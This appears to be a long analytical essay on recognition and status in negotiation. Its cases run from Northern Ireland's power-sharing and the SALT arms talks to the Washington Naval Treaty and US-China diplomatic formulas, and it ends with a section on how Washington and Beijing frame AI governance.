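Treating British and Irish identities equally was easier when the United Kingdom and Ireland were both in the European Union and the border hardly affected daily life. In 2016, 56% of voters in Northern Ireland voted to remain in the EU, but the United Kingdom as a whole voted to leave. Nationalists objected to new checks at the land border with the Republic. The United Kingdom and the EU instead put checks on goods arriving from Great Britain, and many unionists felt these cut them off from their own country.

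Unionists argued that this change needed their consent. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the legal guarantee of consent covers only whether Northern Ireland leaves the United Kingdom. The DUP blocked the power-sharing government for two years in protest at the change. When the government returned in February 2024, Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin became the first nationalist first minister. That December the Assembly renewed the trade rules by 48 votes to 36, with no unionist support. Recognition of their identity did not give unionists a veto over a border they saw as a threat to it.

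### People in neither bloc

Critics such as the political scientist Rupert Taylor argue that the agreement entrenches the division it was meant to manage. Assembly members have to register as "nationalist, unionist or other", and some decisions need a majority of both nationalists and unionists. After the 2022 election there were 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. On such a vote, 19 unionists could defeat a measure that all 71 other members supported, but the 18 members registered as other could not defeat one that all the nationalists and unionists supported.

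Many people outside the Assembly don't fit the two categories either. In the 2021 census, 32% of people described themselves as British only and 29% as Irish only, but 20% chose "Northern Irish" only. The agreement is inconsistent about them. It promises impartiality towards "all the people in the diversity of their identities", but esteem for "both communities".

John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, political scientists who defend power-sharing, reply that the two blocs existed long before 1998 and that the agreement reserves no seats for either. Voters can leave either bloc, and some have done so. The Alliance Party, which belongs to neither, grew from six of 108 seats in 1998 to 17 of 90 in 2022.

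This is a good answer to the claim that the agreement freezes people's identities, but it does not justify counting some members' votes for less. A rule requiring two-thirds of all members would treat everyone equally. Under that rule, nothing could have passed in the 2022 Assembly without the votes of at least seven unionists and five nationalists. But each community's protection would shrink as it lost seats.

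### How much did recognition contribute?

The IRA declared ceasefires in 1994 and 1997, before the agreement. By then both the IRA and the British army had concluded that they could not win by force, so the stalemate probably did more than parity of esteem to stop the killing. But Britain had also offered some recognition before the ceasefires, declaring in 1993 that it had no "selfish strategic or economic interest" in Northern Ireland. This made it easier for republicans to argue that politics could achieve what violence had not.

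Outside pressure helped too. The former US senator George Mitchell chaired the talks, and Tony Blair's new government let Sinn Féin join them before the IRA had given up any weapons.

Earlier failures offer a rough comparison. The Sunningdale Agreement of 1973 also had power-sharing and a promise that Northern Ireland's status would change only with majority consent, but Ireland kept its territorial claim, and a loyalist strike brought down the power-sharing government after five months. In 1985 Britain gave the Irish government a say in Northern Ireland without unionist agreement, and all 15 unionist members of Parliament resigned in protest. The 1998 agreement offered unionists more recognition than either. But it also included parties linked to the paramilitaries and came after many more years of stalemate, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of recognition.

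Recognition probably mattered most in winning consent. If only about 53% of Protestants voted yes, Ireland's decision to drop its claim to Northern Ireland could have secured that majority by persuading just a few in every hundred. The referendum would have passed anyway, but unionist leaders would have found it much harder to share power without a mandate from their own community.

Keeping the settlement going took more than recognition. The DUP opposed the agreement in 1998, partly because it let Sinn Féin into government while the IRA was still armed. The DUP agreed to govern with Sinn Féin in 2007, after the IRA had disarmed and Sinn Féin had accepted the police.

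## What did recognition as an equal do for arms control?

Like the two communities in Northern Ireland, the Soviet Union wanted equal respect during the Cold War, but from a rival state, the United States. **Strategic parity** means rough equality in nuclear forces and the other power's acknowledgement of it. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had the forces but not the acknowledgement. It got that in May 1972, in the same week as the first limits on the two countries' nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about whether the recognition made the limits possible or whether both governments just wanted to slow an expensive race that neither could win.

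### Why equal standing mattered in Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this again. The Soviet Union then built missiles very quickly, and *The New Balance in Asia* dates its parity with the United States to about 1968.

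The political scientists Larson and Shevchenko explain this sort of behaviour in *Status Seekers* (2010) with social identity theory, which holds that people want their groups to compare well with others. Their *Quest for Status* describes how a state that feels looked down on can copy the leading powers, compete with them, or look for a new field in which to excel. The Soviet missile programme fits the strategy of competition. *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), also by Larson and Shevchenko, argues that Mikhail Gorbachev later looked for a new field, hoping that the Soviet Union could become great by promoting principles for a new world order while it cut its commitments abroad.

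The historian Sergey Radchenko makes a similar case from Soviet archives in *To Run the World*. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Radchenko's book by Pomar, Stoner and colleagues, Kathryn Stoner accepts that Soviet leaders from Stalin to Brezhnev badly wanted recognition, but objects that Radchenko neglects economics, technology and domestic politics. She also thinks that Gorbachev doesn't fit the pattern, whereas Larson and Shevchenko argue that he does. A theory that can explain both building missiles and giving them up needs independent evidence of what leaders were thinking.

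In April 1972 Henry Kissinger went secretly to Moscow to prepare Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. According to the declassified White House record, Brezhnev said he had found a photograph of himself with Nixon, who had probably paid no attention to him when they met years before. Kissinger told him that the United States was dealing with the Soviet Union as a complete equal, with "no pretense of a position of strength". Brezhnev soon brought up a toast in China in which Nixon had said that the United States and China held the future of the world in their hands. Kissinger explained that the toast came at the end of a long banquet with a lot of mao tai, and Brezhnev asked whether Nixon felt a bit bad about it.

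According to a White House record, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger in June that his leaders considered the personal relationship between Brezhnev and Nixon the summit's greatest success. Dobrynin was delivering a thank-you message, so he may have been flattering his hosts. But Brezhnev's complaint about the toast was hardly flattery, and it gained him nothing material.

### The 1972 settlement

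Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for missile defences, an idea that Soviet and American scientists had already discussed in unofficial meetings. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers at unequal levels for five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
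|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The submarine figures come from FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972). The agreement gives no totals for land-based missiles, so those figures are the usual estimates. To add launchers at sea, each side had to scrap the same number of old ones.

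The Soviet Union therefore got nearly 40% more launchers. But the agreement left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The United States was ahead in MIRVs and had roughly twice as many warheads overall. It had no plans to build more launchers before 1977, while the Soviet Union was building them fast. A critical analysis republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reports that supporters of the agreement compared its limits with the forces they expected the Soviet Union to have after five more years without an agreement. By that comparison, the United States gave up very little.

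The two governments disagreed about what the extra Soviet submarines were for. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, said they partly compensated for British and French submarines and for American submarine bases abroad. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected this reasoning. Both men repeated their statements on the day of the signing (FAS).

Three days later Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, which set no limits on weapons. The text bases relations on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage" ("The World and Japan" Database, *Basic Principles of Relations*, 1972). It lists recognition of each other's security interests, "based on the principle of equality", as a prerequisite for peace, and describes attempts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense as inconsistent with these aims.

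American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* reports that the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the United States accepted it almost unchanged. It argues that the declaration covered up the two countries' real conflicts and was bound to disappoint. The declaration was close to a pure act of recognition, and the American government probably thought it was giving away only words. Soviet officials treated it as more than words. In February 1973 Arbatov, the Kremlin's leading expert on the United States, wrote in *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations* that it had turned peaceful coexistence into the main contractual principle between the two states.

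### Americans ask for equality too

The unequal ceilings caused more trouble in Washington than in Moscow. In September 1972, Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente (the relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union), got Congress to add an amendment to its approval of the Interim Agreement. In it, Congress asked the president to make sure that no future treaty left the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*.

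This made it much harder to trade one kind of advantage for another. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs published in Time, Kissinger recalls that in March 1974 Brezhnev seemed willing to let the Soviet Union keep more launchers while the United States had more MIRVed missiles, 1,100 to the Soviet Union's 1,000. Kissinger thought a lead of 100 was too small and asked for a much larger one, which Brezhnev at first refused.

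By November 1974, when President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok, the Americans wanted equal totals. The White House's record shows that military need had little to do with it. Brezhnev asked about an agreement in which the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States more MIRVs throughout. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds, because the last 200 American launchers under an equal ceiling would be old systems, useless against the Soviet Union. Ford agreed on substance but said that he could not sell unequal numbers to Congress or the public, and that someone less committed to détente might use them to win the next election.

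Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, answered that his leaders would face questions too. Equal totals left out American nuclear aircraft based in Europe and the British and French forces, all of which could hit the Soviet Union. Ford offered to stop using the nuclear submarine base at Rota, in Spain, after 1983. Brezhnev then proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, which he said he and Ford could easily explain to their peoples as full equality.

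Kissinger may have exaggerated his preference for unequal numbers to please Brezhnev. In his memoir, quoted by the Ford Library, Ford remembers the defence secretary and the military chiefs urging equal numbers but expecting to have to compromise, and Kissinger telling him to "hang tough". Still, nobody involved argued that the United States needed the extra 200 launchers to defend itself.

The next day Ford asked for a limit of 200 on heavy Soviet missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger said that the limit would make no strategic difference but would have "significant symbolic importance in the United States". Dobrynin told his colleagues that they would not want more than 200 anyway, but Brezhnev and Gromyko insisted on keeping the right to exceed it. Ford dropped the request. According to the White House record, Kissinger offered to bet any amount that the Soviet Union would never go over 200.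 It eventually put MIRVs on about 300, which shows that negotiators can be wrong about which terms are only symbolic.

The same record shows the start of a more serious dispute. Ford offered to count "ballistic" missiles carried by aircraft towards the American total. When Brezhnev summed up the deal, he said only "missiles", and Kissinger agreed to write it down in Brezhnev's words. The Soviet side then argued that the deal also covered cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and in which the United States was well ahead. That argument, and another over whether the Soviet Backfire bomber counted, helped delay SALT II until June 1979.

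SALT II kept equal totals of 2,400 launchers, falling to 2,250, but it did not satisfy the critics. It allowed the Soviet Union 308 heavy missiles and the United States none. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, compared the forces by throw-weight, the load that missiles can carry, and on that measure the Soviet Union was far ahead. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, he thought the Soviet Union might either stop its build-up at parity or seek superiority. Equal numbers of launchers did not reassure anyone who suspected it of seeking superiority. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty. The Senate never voted, though both sides largely kept to the limits until 1986.

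### What "equality" covered

To most American politicians, equality meant the same number of weapons. Soviet negotiators preferred "equal security", which took account of geography, American bases and the nuclear forces of American allies. Soviet leaders also thought that parity entitled them to an equal say in world affairs. Zenko's *You Might Have Missed* notes that in 1973 Kissinger passed on what was apparently Brezhnev's remark that he and the president were the only ones who could handle things.

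The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours soon tested this. Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet and American force to Egypt and hinted that he might otherwise act alone. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert, then ran the peace talks largely without the Soviet Union. To Soviet leaders, this looked like the unilateral advantage that the Basic Principles had ruled out.

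Americans made the same complaint about Angola, where Soviet supplies and Cuban troops helped a Marxist movement win power in 1975 and 1976. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* argues that Soviet leaders saw no contradiction between negotiating over arms and backing such movements. They had always said that peaceful coexistence did not end the struggle between social systems, and they could point out that the United States was backing the other side in Angola. Ford, who was running for election, stopped using the word "détente".

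There was another clash over trade. Kissinger says in Time that quiet diplomacy helped raise Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union from 400 people in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973, and that the Soviets had promised him 45,000. Jackson then sponsored a law that publicly made emigration a condition of normal trade terms. In January 1975 the Soviet Union rejected the trade agreement, and emigration fell sharply. Soviet leaders had been willing to make the concession in private, but by setting a public condition, Congress treated Soviet laws as its own business. Kissinger had reason to blame Jackson, and Congress had also capped the loans that made the trade agreement attractive, so hurt pride was probably only part of the reason for the rejection.

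The two countries were rivals in Africa and the Middle East anyway, so the Basic Principles did not cause these quarrels, but they did let each country accuse the other of breaking a promise. Recognition worked better in the arms talks, where negotiators eventually had to turn "equality" into a number.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Fifty years earlier, the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 had openly given its members unequal ranks. It limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%.

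The treaty worked well for about a decade. Japan had reasons to accept it that were unrelated to rank. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Japan's delegates said they wanted to escape a defence burden that was stifling industry. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer at home.

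The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee emphasises status instead. His theory, summarised in LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status*, is that rising powers will accept rules that hurt their material interests if an institution is open and fair enough to give them symbolic equality. In *Ascending Order* he argues that Japan accepted the smaller fleet to stay in the "Big Three" with Britain and the United States. The Americans also proposed to scrap far more of their own tonnage than they asked Japan to scrap, and participants in a workshop described by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) thought this display of fairness influenced Japanese cooperation.

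If so, the United States later undid the effect. In 1919 the great powers had already rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant. In 1924 Congress banned Japanese immigration, which in Mukherjee's view convinced many moderates that the West would never accept Japan as an equal and strengthened opponents of the treaty. But Oh (2025) asks why Japan stayed committed to the naval system until 1930 if the insults of 1919 and 1924 mattered so much.

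Opponents of the ratio also had a military argument. Japanese planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be 50% larger than theirs to win. If Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, which opponents considered tolerable, the American fleet would be 43% larger and Japan could expect to win. At 60%, which they considered humiliating, the American fleet would be 67% larger and Japan could expect to lose.

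*Time* reported that Japan's chief delegate, Reijiro Wakatsuki, again sought 70% at the London conference of 1930, this time for the whole fleet. He got close to it overall but not in heavy cruisers. The navy's hardliners were furious, and an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds. Peter Mauch's *Return to great power competition* describes a public relations campaign that naval officers ran throughout the treaty years to sustain the grievance, at first through friendly journalists and from 1933 more openly.

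By 1934 Japan had gone from seeking 70% to demanding the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so a better ratio might not have kept it in the treaty system.

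### Status or material interest?

The material explanation of SALT is that the Soviet Union had caught up, so the United States acknowledged a fact it could not change, and both sides wanted to save money. The timing doesn't favour this explanation over one based on recognition. The Soviet Union had refused an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, which fits the material explanation, but a proud government would also refuse to freeze its own inferiority.

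Saving money explains the ABM Treaty better than it explains the limits on offensive missiles. Missile defences would have been enormously expensive, and the treaty stopped both sides from building large ones. But offensive forces kept growing. Between 1972 and 1980, the number of American strategic warheads nearly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

Recent historians make a stronger material argument, that the United States used SALT to limit the number of Soviet weapons without limiting its own technological lead. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025) summarises this argument and extends it to the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991. Both sides said they wanted "strategic stability", a phrase that the United States and China also adopted in 2026. But the final treaty cut the heavy Soviet missiles that Washington feared most and left advanced American weapons relatively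 unrestricted. If Cameron is right, the United States recognised the Soviet Union as an equal in words while competing for an advantage over it.

That is compatible with status mattering to Soviet leaders, and might even explain why the American approach worked. The best evidence for the status explanation is that Moscow wanted the Basic Principles even though they limited no weapons and saved no money. Vladivostok is also good evidence that status mattered, but mostly to the Americans. Brezhnev was willing to discuss unequal numbers in both directions, while Ford needed 200 launchers of little military use so that nobody could say he had accepted second place.

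Equality at Vladivostok required little military sacrifice because both countries could already destroy each other many times over. It would have required much more in 1922. Britain and the United States had to spread their ships across several oceans, so a Japanese navy as large as either of theirs would have dominated the western Pacific. Yet Japan did not gain from rejecting its lower rank, because the United States could build ships much faster. In 1941 Japanese planners estimated that their navy was about 70% as strong as the American one, the ratio they had always wanted, but would fall to 30% by 1944.

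## How do face and status affect negotiation with China?

Chinese leaders, like Soviet ones, have long wanted the United States to treat their country as an equal. Western writers often explain this with the idea of **face**, a person's or state's standing in the eyes of others, which people can give, save or lose in public. The idea is useful if it helps predict what Chinese negotiators will accept, but it can become an excuse for not asking them what they want.

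### What face means

In 1944 the anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin distinguished two Chinese words for face. *Lian* is a reputation for decency, which people lose by behaving badly. *Mianzi* is prestige that comes from success and display, and other people can add to it by showing respect. Diplomats who talk about giving face mostly mean *mianzi*. A president can give it by meeting a guest at the foot of the aircraft stairs, or withhold it by sending a junior official.

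In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman, writing mainly about North Americans, described face as the good opinion people claim for themselves through the part they play in an encounter. He observed that people usually protect each other's face as well as their own, because one person's humiliation makes the encounter unpleasant for everyone.

Richard Solomon, who had worked on Henry Kissinger's staff, studied American negotiations with China between 1967 and 1984 for the US government. His book *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* argues that Chinese officials' most distinctive habit is cultivating personal relationships. They pick out a sympathetic foreigner, call him an "old friend", entertain him generously and later appeal to his sense of obligation. They also press the other side to state its position first, and seek early agreement on general principles that they may later accuse it of violating.

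Solomon relied mostly on American records and memories, and he did not systematically compare Chinese negotiators with those of other countries. Some of the tactics he describes, such as flattery and letting the other side name its terms first, are also common in ordinary sales. But his point about principles is specific enough to check against later negotiations.

In *China's New Nationalism* (2004), the political scientist Peter Gries argues that Chinese nationalism comes from the public too, not only from the Communist Party. Many Chinese people care about their country's standing for its own sake, and the party's legitimacy depends partly on defending it. One of his main cases is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. Gries read letters and poems that people had sent to a Chinese newspaper, and concluded that their anger was genuine.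 President Bill Clinton apologised several times, but Chinese state media waited days to report his apologies.

### Is "face" a stereotype?

Gries points out that concern for standing is not peculiar to China. Gerald Ford's insistence on equal missile numbers in 1974 was also about standing, but it is not usually described as an American obsession with face. Treating the Chinese as unusually touchy also makes it easy to dismiss a real grievance, such as three deaths in an embassy, as hurt pride.

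Governments can also use face tactically. In *Powerful Patriots*, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss compares two crises. The Chinese government allowed large protests after the Belgrade bombing, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American aircraft. Weiss argues that allowing a protest signals resolve, because the government may struggle to stop it, while preventing one signals that it wants a deal. The public may really have been angry both times, as Gries would expect, but the government chose when to let foreigners see that anger.

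Chinese leaders also seem to have some room to back down. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China about a dispute over islands that Japan controls. People disapproved less of a retreat if their leaders justified it by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation. This is a kind of reframing, and the result suggests that a negotiator can help by leaving the other side a respectable reason to compromise.

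### The "very sorry" letter

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24. China said the American plane had turned suddenly into the fighter, while the United States said the fighter had flown dangerously close to a slower aircraft in international airspace.

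China demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and make a formal apology (*daoqian*). The Americans refused to apologise for something they did not think was their fault, but they gradually softened their language. Secretary of State Colin Powell first expressed regret and later said he was sorry about the pilot.

On 11 April the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave China's foreign minister a letter that used the words "very sorry" twice, first for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and then because the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. The letter contained no admission of blame for the collision.

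The two governments then translated the American letter differently. The American embassy's Chinese version used *wanxi*, which expresses sorrow at a loss, for the first "very sorry", and *baoqian*, an everyday word for "sorry", for the second. Chinese state media used *shenbiao qianyi*, "to express deep apology", which sounds more like an admission of fault but still stops short of *daoqian*, "to apologise". Chinese newspapers could report that the Americans had apologised, while Powell told Americans there had been nothing to apologise for. China released the crew the next day.

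The letter probably helped, since the crew left within a day of its delivery and the two sides had spent most of the previous week arguing about its wording. But China also had material reasons to end the crisis, because it was about to join the World Trade Organization and Beijing was bidding for the 2008 Olympics. The letter may have determined when and how China released the crew more than whether it did.

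Vague wording was also unusually safe in this case because China only had to let the crew go in return. Once the crew had flown home, it no longer mattered much what "very sorry" meant.

The letter did not settle anything else. China would not let the plane fly out, so the Americans had to take it apart and send it home on a Russian cargo aircraft. China asked for about $1 million in expenses and rejected an American offer of $34,567. Before the end of April, President George W. Bush approved the largest package of arms for Taiwan in almost a decade. Reconnaissance flights resumed in May.

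### What did ping-pong diplomacy cause?

At the world table tennis championships in Nagoya, Japan, in April 1971, an American player, Glenn Cowan, got on the Chinese team's bus. In a small, friendly gesture, Zhuang Zedong, a former world champion, gave him a silk picture of mountains. Newspapers published photographs of the two men, and China invited the American team to visit. The Chinese foreign ministry had advised against the invitation, and Mao Zedong had at first agreed with the ministry, then changed his mind.

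The Americans arrived on 10 April. They were far weaker players, but the Chinese men beat them by only 5–3 and the women by 5–4, almost certainly out of courtesy. Premier Zhou Enlai received the visitors and told them they had opened a new chapter in relations between the two peoples. The same day, Nixon announced that he was relaxing the American trade embargo. Kissinger went secretly to Beijing in July, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

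The two governments had already been approaching each other before the table tennis players met, so the players were not solely responsible for the improvement in relations. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, which gave China a strong reason to want better relations with the United States. Nixon had been easing restrictions on trade and travel since that year. In December 1970, Zhou sent word through Pakistan that an American envoy would be welcome to discuss Taiwan.

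The visit could still have helped in two ways. It let Mao show his own people and the Soviet Union that Americans were now acceptable guests, without committing him to anything, and it let Nixon see how the American public would react. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who wanted to admit communist China to the United Nations rose from 35% in October 1970 to 45% in May 1971. Other events may have caused some of that increase, but Nixon could at least see from the poll that he could go further without much risk. The invitation was useful because both leaders already wanted to meet, and a similar invitation in 1965 would probably have achieved nothing.

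### From "great power relations" to "strategic stability"

Since then, much of the argument about status has been over the official phrase for the relationship. In 1997 Jiang Zemin and Clinton said they would build toward a "constructive strategic partnership". In a joint statement in 2009, Barack Obama and Hu Jintao called respect for each other's "core interests" extremely important. China uses this term for matters on which it says it will not compromise, above all Taiwan, so the term works much like a declaration of sacred values. Critics attacked the sentence. In the next joint statement, in 2011, the two governments dropped "core interests" but agreed on a partnership based on "mutual respect and mutual benefit".

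Xi Jinping then promoted a "new type of great power relations", which Chinese officials later translated as "major-country relations". He told Obama in 2013 that it meant no confrontation, mutual respect and win-win cooperation. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, briefly adopted the phrase. But *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted* (Yew, 2026) explains that the administration never fully embraced it, because "mutual respect" might oblige the United States to defer to China's core interests. When Xi made a state visit in 2015, the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) focused on how to "constructively manage our differences".

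Xi tried again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He proposed a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which he defined as cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and the promise of peace (Cao, 2026, *China, US set out new vision for ties*). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), used the phrase but added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". It does not contain the words "respect" or "Taiwan".

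Yu (2026), in *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?*, says that "constructive strategic stability" was the first description of their relationship that the Chinese and US governments had publicly shared in years. Some Chinese observers took it as a sign that Washington had finally begun to treat Beijing as an equal. China's interest in the phrase may also have been tactical, since CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that Xi wanted to prolong the truce in the trade war and gain time.

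### Adding "respect"

Xi's visit to Washington in September included many symbolic gestures. Trump met him at the aircraft, which American presidents rarely do for foreign leaders, after service members had got down on their hands and knees to smooth the red carpet. Nearly 500 troops took part in the welcome the next morning (Yew). Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* that the visit showed off personal diplomacy more than economic breakthroughs.

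Over tea on 25 September, the two presidents agreed on a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In its account, Xi states this formula. The remarks it attributes to Trump are friendly but do not include those three words.

American statements put less weight on the formula. Ewall-Wice (2026), in *Trump's Humiliation by Xi Confirmed in 19-Word Statement*, quotes a senior official's entire summary of the visit, which lists topics such as trade but does not mention the formula. The title of the White House fact sheet released late that night, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), keeps the two words that Washington had chosen in May but omits the one that Beijing had added. However, Yew treats the addition as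 something both leaders agreed to, and leaving a word out of a title does not amount to rejecting it.

The word "respect" is also less new than the reaction suggests. It appeared in the 2011 statement, and Vice President Mike Pence said in a 2019 speech, published by the USC US-China Institute, that Trump wanted a relationship with China based on "candor, fairness, and mutual respect". Pence treated respecting China as compatible with criticising it, and in the same speech condemned its repression of religious believers and its military expansion.

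China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a very different definition in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* (2026). The table compares his explanation of the three words with how Trump and his officials have used them.

| Word | Wang Yi's explanation | American use |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Each side respects the other's sovereignty, territorial integrity, social system, core interests and major concerns | Pence combined it with open criticism; Trump, in a toast in May, linked it with commerce |
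| Fairness | Both sides benefit, and neither seeks "unilateral absolute advantage" | Better terms for American companies |
| Reciprocity | The two countries are equal in sovereignty and neither stands above the other | Each side opens its markets to the other |

The American meanings of "fair" and "reciprocal" go back at least to Trump's first visit to Beijing. He used both words about trade in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump's Visit to China* (2017).

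The Chinese word for "reciprocity", *duideng*, can describe an exchange of equal favours or a meeting between people of equal rank. In CCTV News' *基于尊重、公平、对等 中美共同构建建设性战略稳定关系* (2026), the scholar Diao Daming says it covers both balanced obligations and equal status. Xinhua translates it as "reciprocity" in its English reports but as *ravenstvo*, "equality", in its Russian report *Китай и США договорились совместно выстраивать отношения конструктивной стратегической стабильности* (2026). An American negotiator may therefore think he has won a promise about tariffs while his Chinese counterpart thinks he has won an acknowledgement of rank.

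### Courtesy or concession?

The formula is arguably harmless because it changed no law and committed nobody to a particular act. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that American policy on Taiwan was unchanged. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, even reads "fairness and reciprocity" as a condition that protects American interests. The Chinese government's expectations also seem modest in places. The Beijing Review editorial *Stable, constructive relations* (2026) describes the framework as a safety barrier that keeps conflicts under control without resolving them.

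The 2009 joint statement is a useful precedent. It went further than the 2026 formula, since Obama explicitly endorsed respect for core interests. Two months later his administration announced $6.4 billion of arms sales to Taiwan anyway, and China suspended military exchanges. The statement may have made the quarrel worse, because China could complain of a broken promise as well as an unfriendly act.

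Solomon described this pattern, in which a principle that sounded like a courtesy later becomes a standard for judging the other side's behaviour. Harding fears that China will use the strategic stability agreement this way, calling an arms sale a breach and retaliating. Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the two sides meant different things from the start. Washington wanted economic calm, while Beijing wanted caution over Taiwan and new language for describing the relationship. Wang's definitions also apply beyond Taiwan. China could cite respect for its "social system" to oppose criticism of its human rights record, and the ban on "unilateral absolute advantage" to oppose American controls on technology exports.

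There are some signs of movement on Taiwan, but it is hard to attribute them to the word "respect". In May Trump called arms sales to the island a "very good negotiating chip" (Harding). The same month an acting navy secretary said the United States was pausing sales to save munitions for its war with Iran, although the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, denied any connection. Trump and the navy secretary both spoke before the word entered the formula. Yu thinks Trump's rhetoric and his priorities elsewhere may have led Chinese strategists to doubt that the United States would fight for Taiwan. If so, his remarks about the island matter more than the description of the relationship.

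Xi does not appear to think the formula settled the matter, since he pressed Trump during the same visit for stronger wording against Taiwanese independence.

Much of the risk comes from combining two kinds of recognition in one formula. The United States concedes almost nothing by acknowledging China as a sovereign equal, since that is already a principle of the United Nations Charter, but deferring to China's core interests could do Taiwan great harm. Wang put the first under "reciprocity" and the second under "respect". If the American government accepts both words without comment, his definitions will remain the most detailed on record. It could avoid this by publishing its own definitions on the same day, as the two sides did with their disagreements in Shanghai in 1972. China might then value the formula less, but it would have a weaker case for calling the next arms sale to Taiwan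 a betrayal.

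## How do Washington and Beijing present AI governance to each other?

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an official dialogue on artificial intelligence. They announced it in almost identical words but gave it different names. The two governments had already been describing AI governance differently for several years. American officials usually talk about winning a race, while Chinese officials talk about every country's equal right to take part.

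### Leadership and equal rights

In January 2025 Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, starts from the premise that the United States is racing for that dominance and that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. In the plan, the White House accuses international bodies of favouring burdensome rules and recommends countering Chinese influence in them. In September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

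This had changed only a little by late 2026. The White House website lists "Lead the World in AI" first among its priorities. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has led the AI talks with China. On 10 November he spoke of how "two nations" could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was treating China as a leader too, a gentler position than "dominance".

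China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and that companies providing AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, China published its own action plan, promising to help developing countries build up their AI. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

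Chinese officials have kept to these themes. On 28 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for a central role for the United Nations and a fair system of global governance, and said China was also ready to keep talking to the United States. In November, a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, replied in wording very close to that of 2023 that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles.

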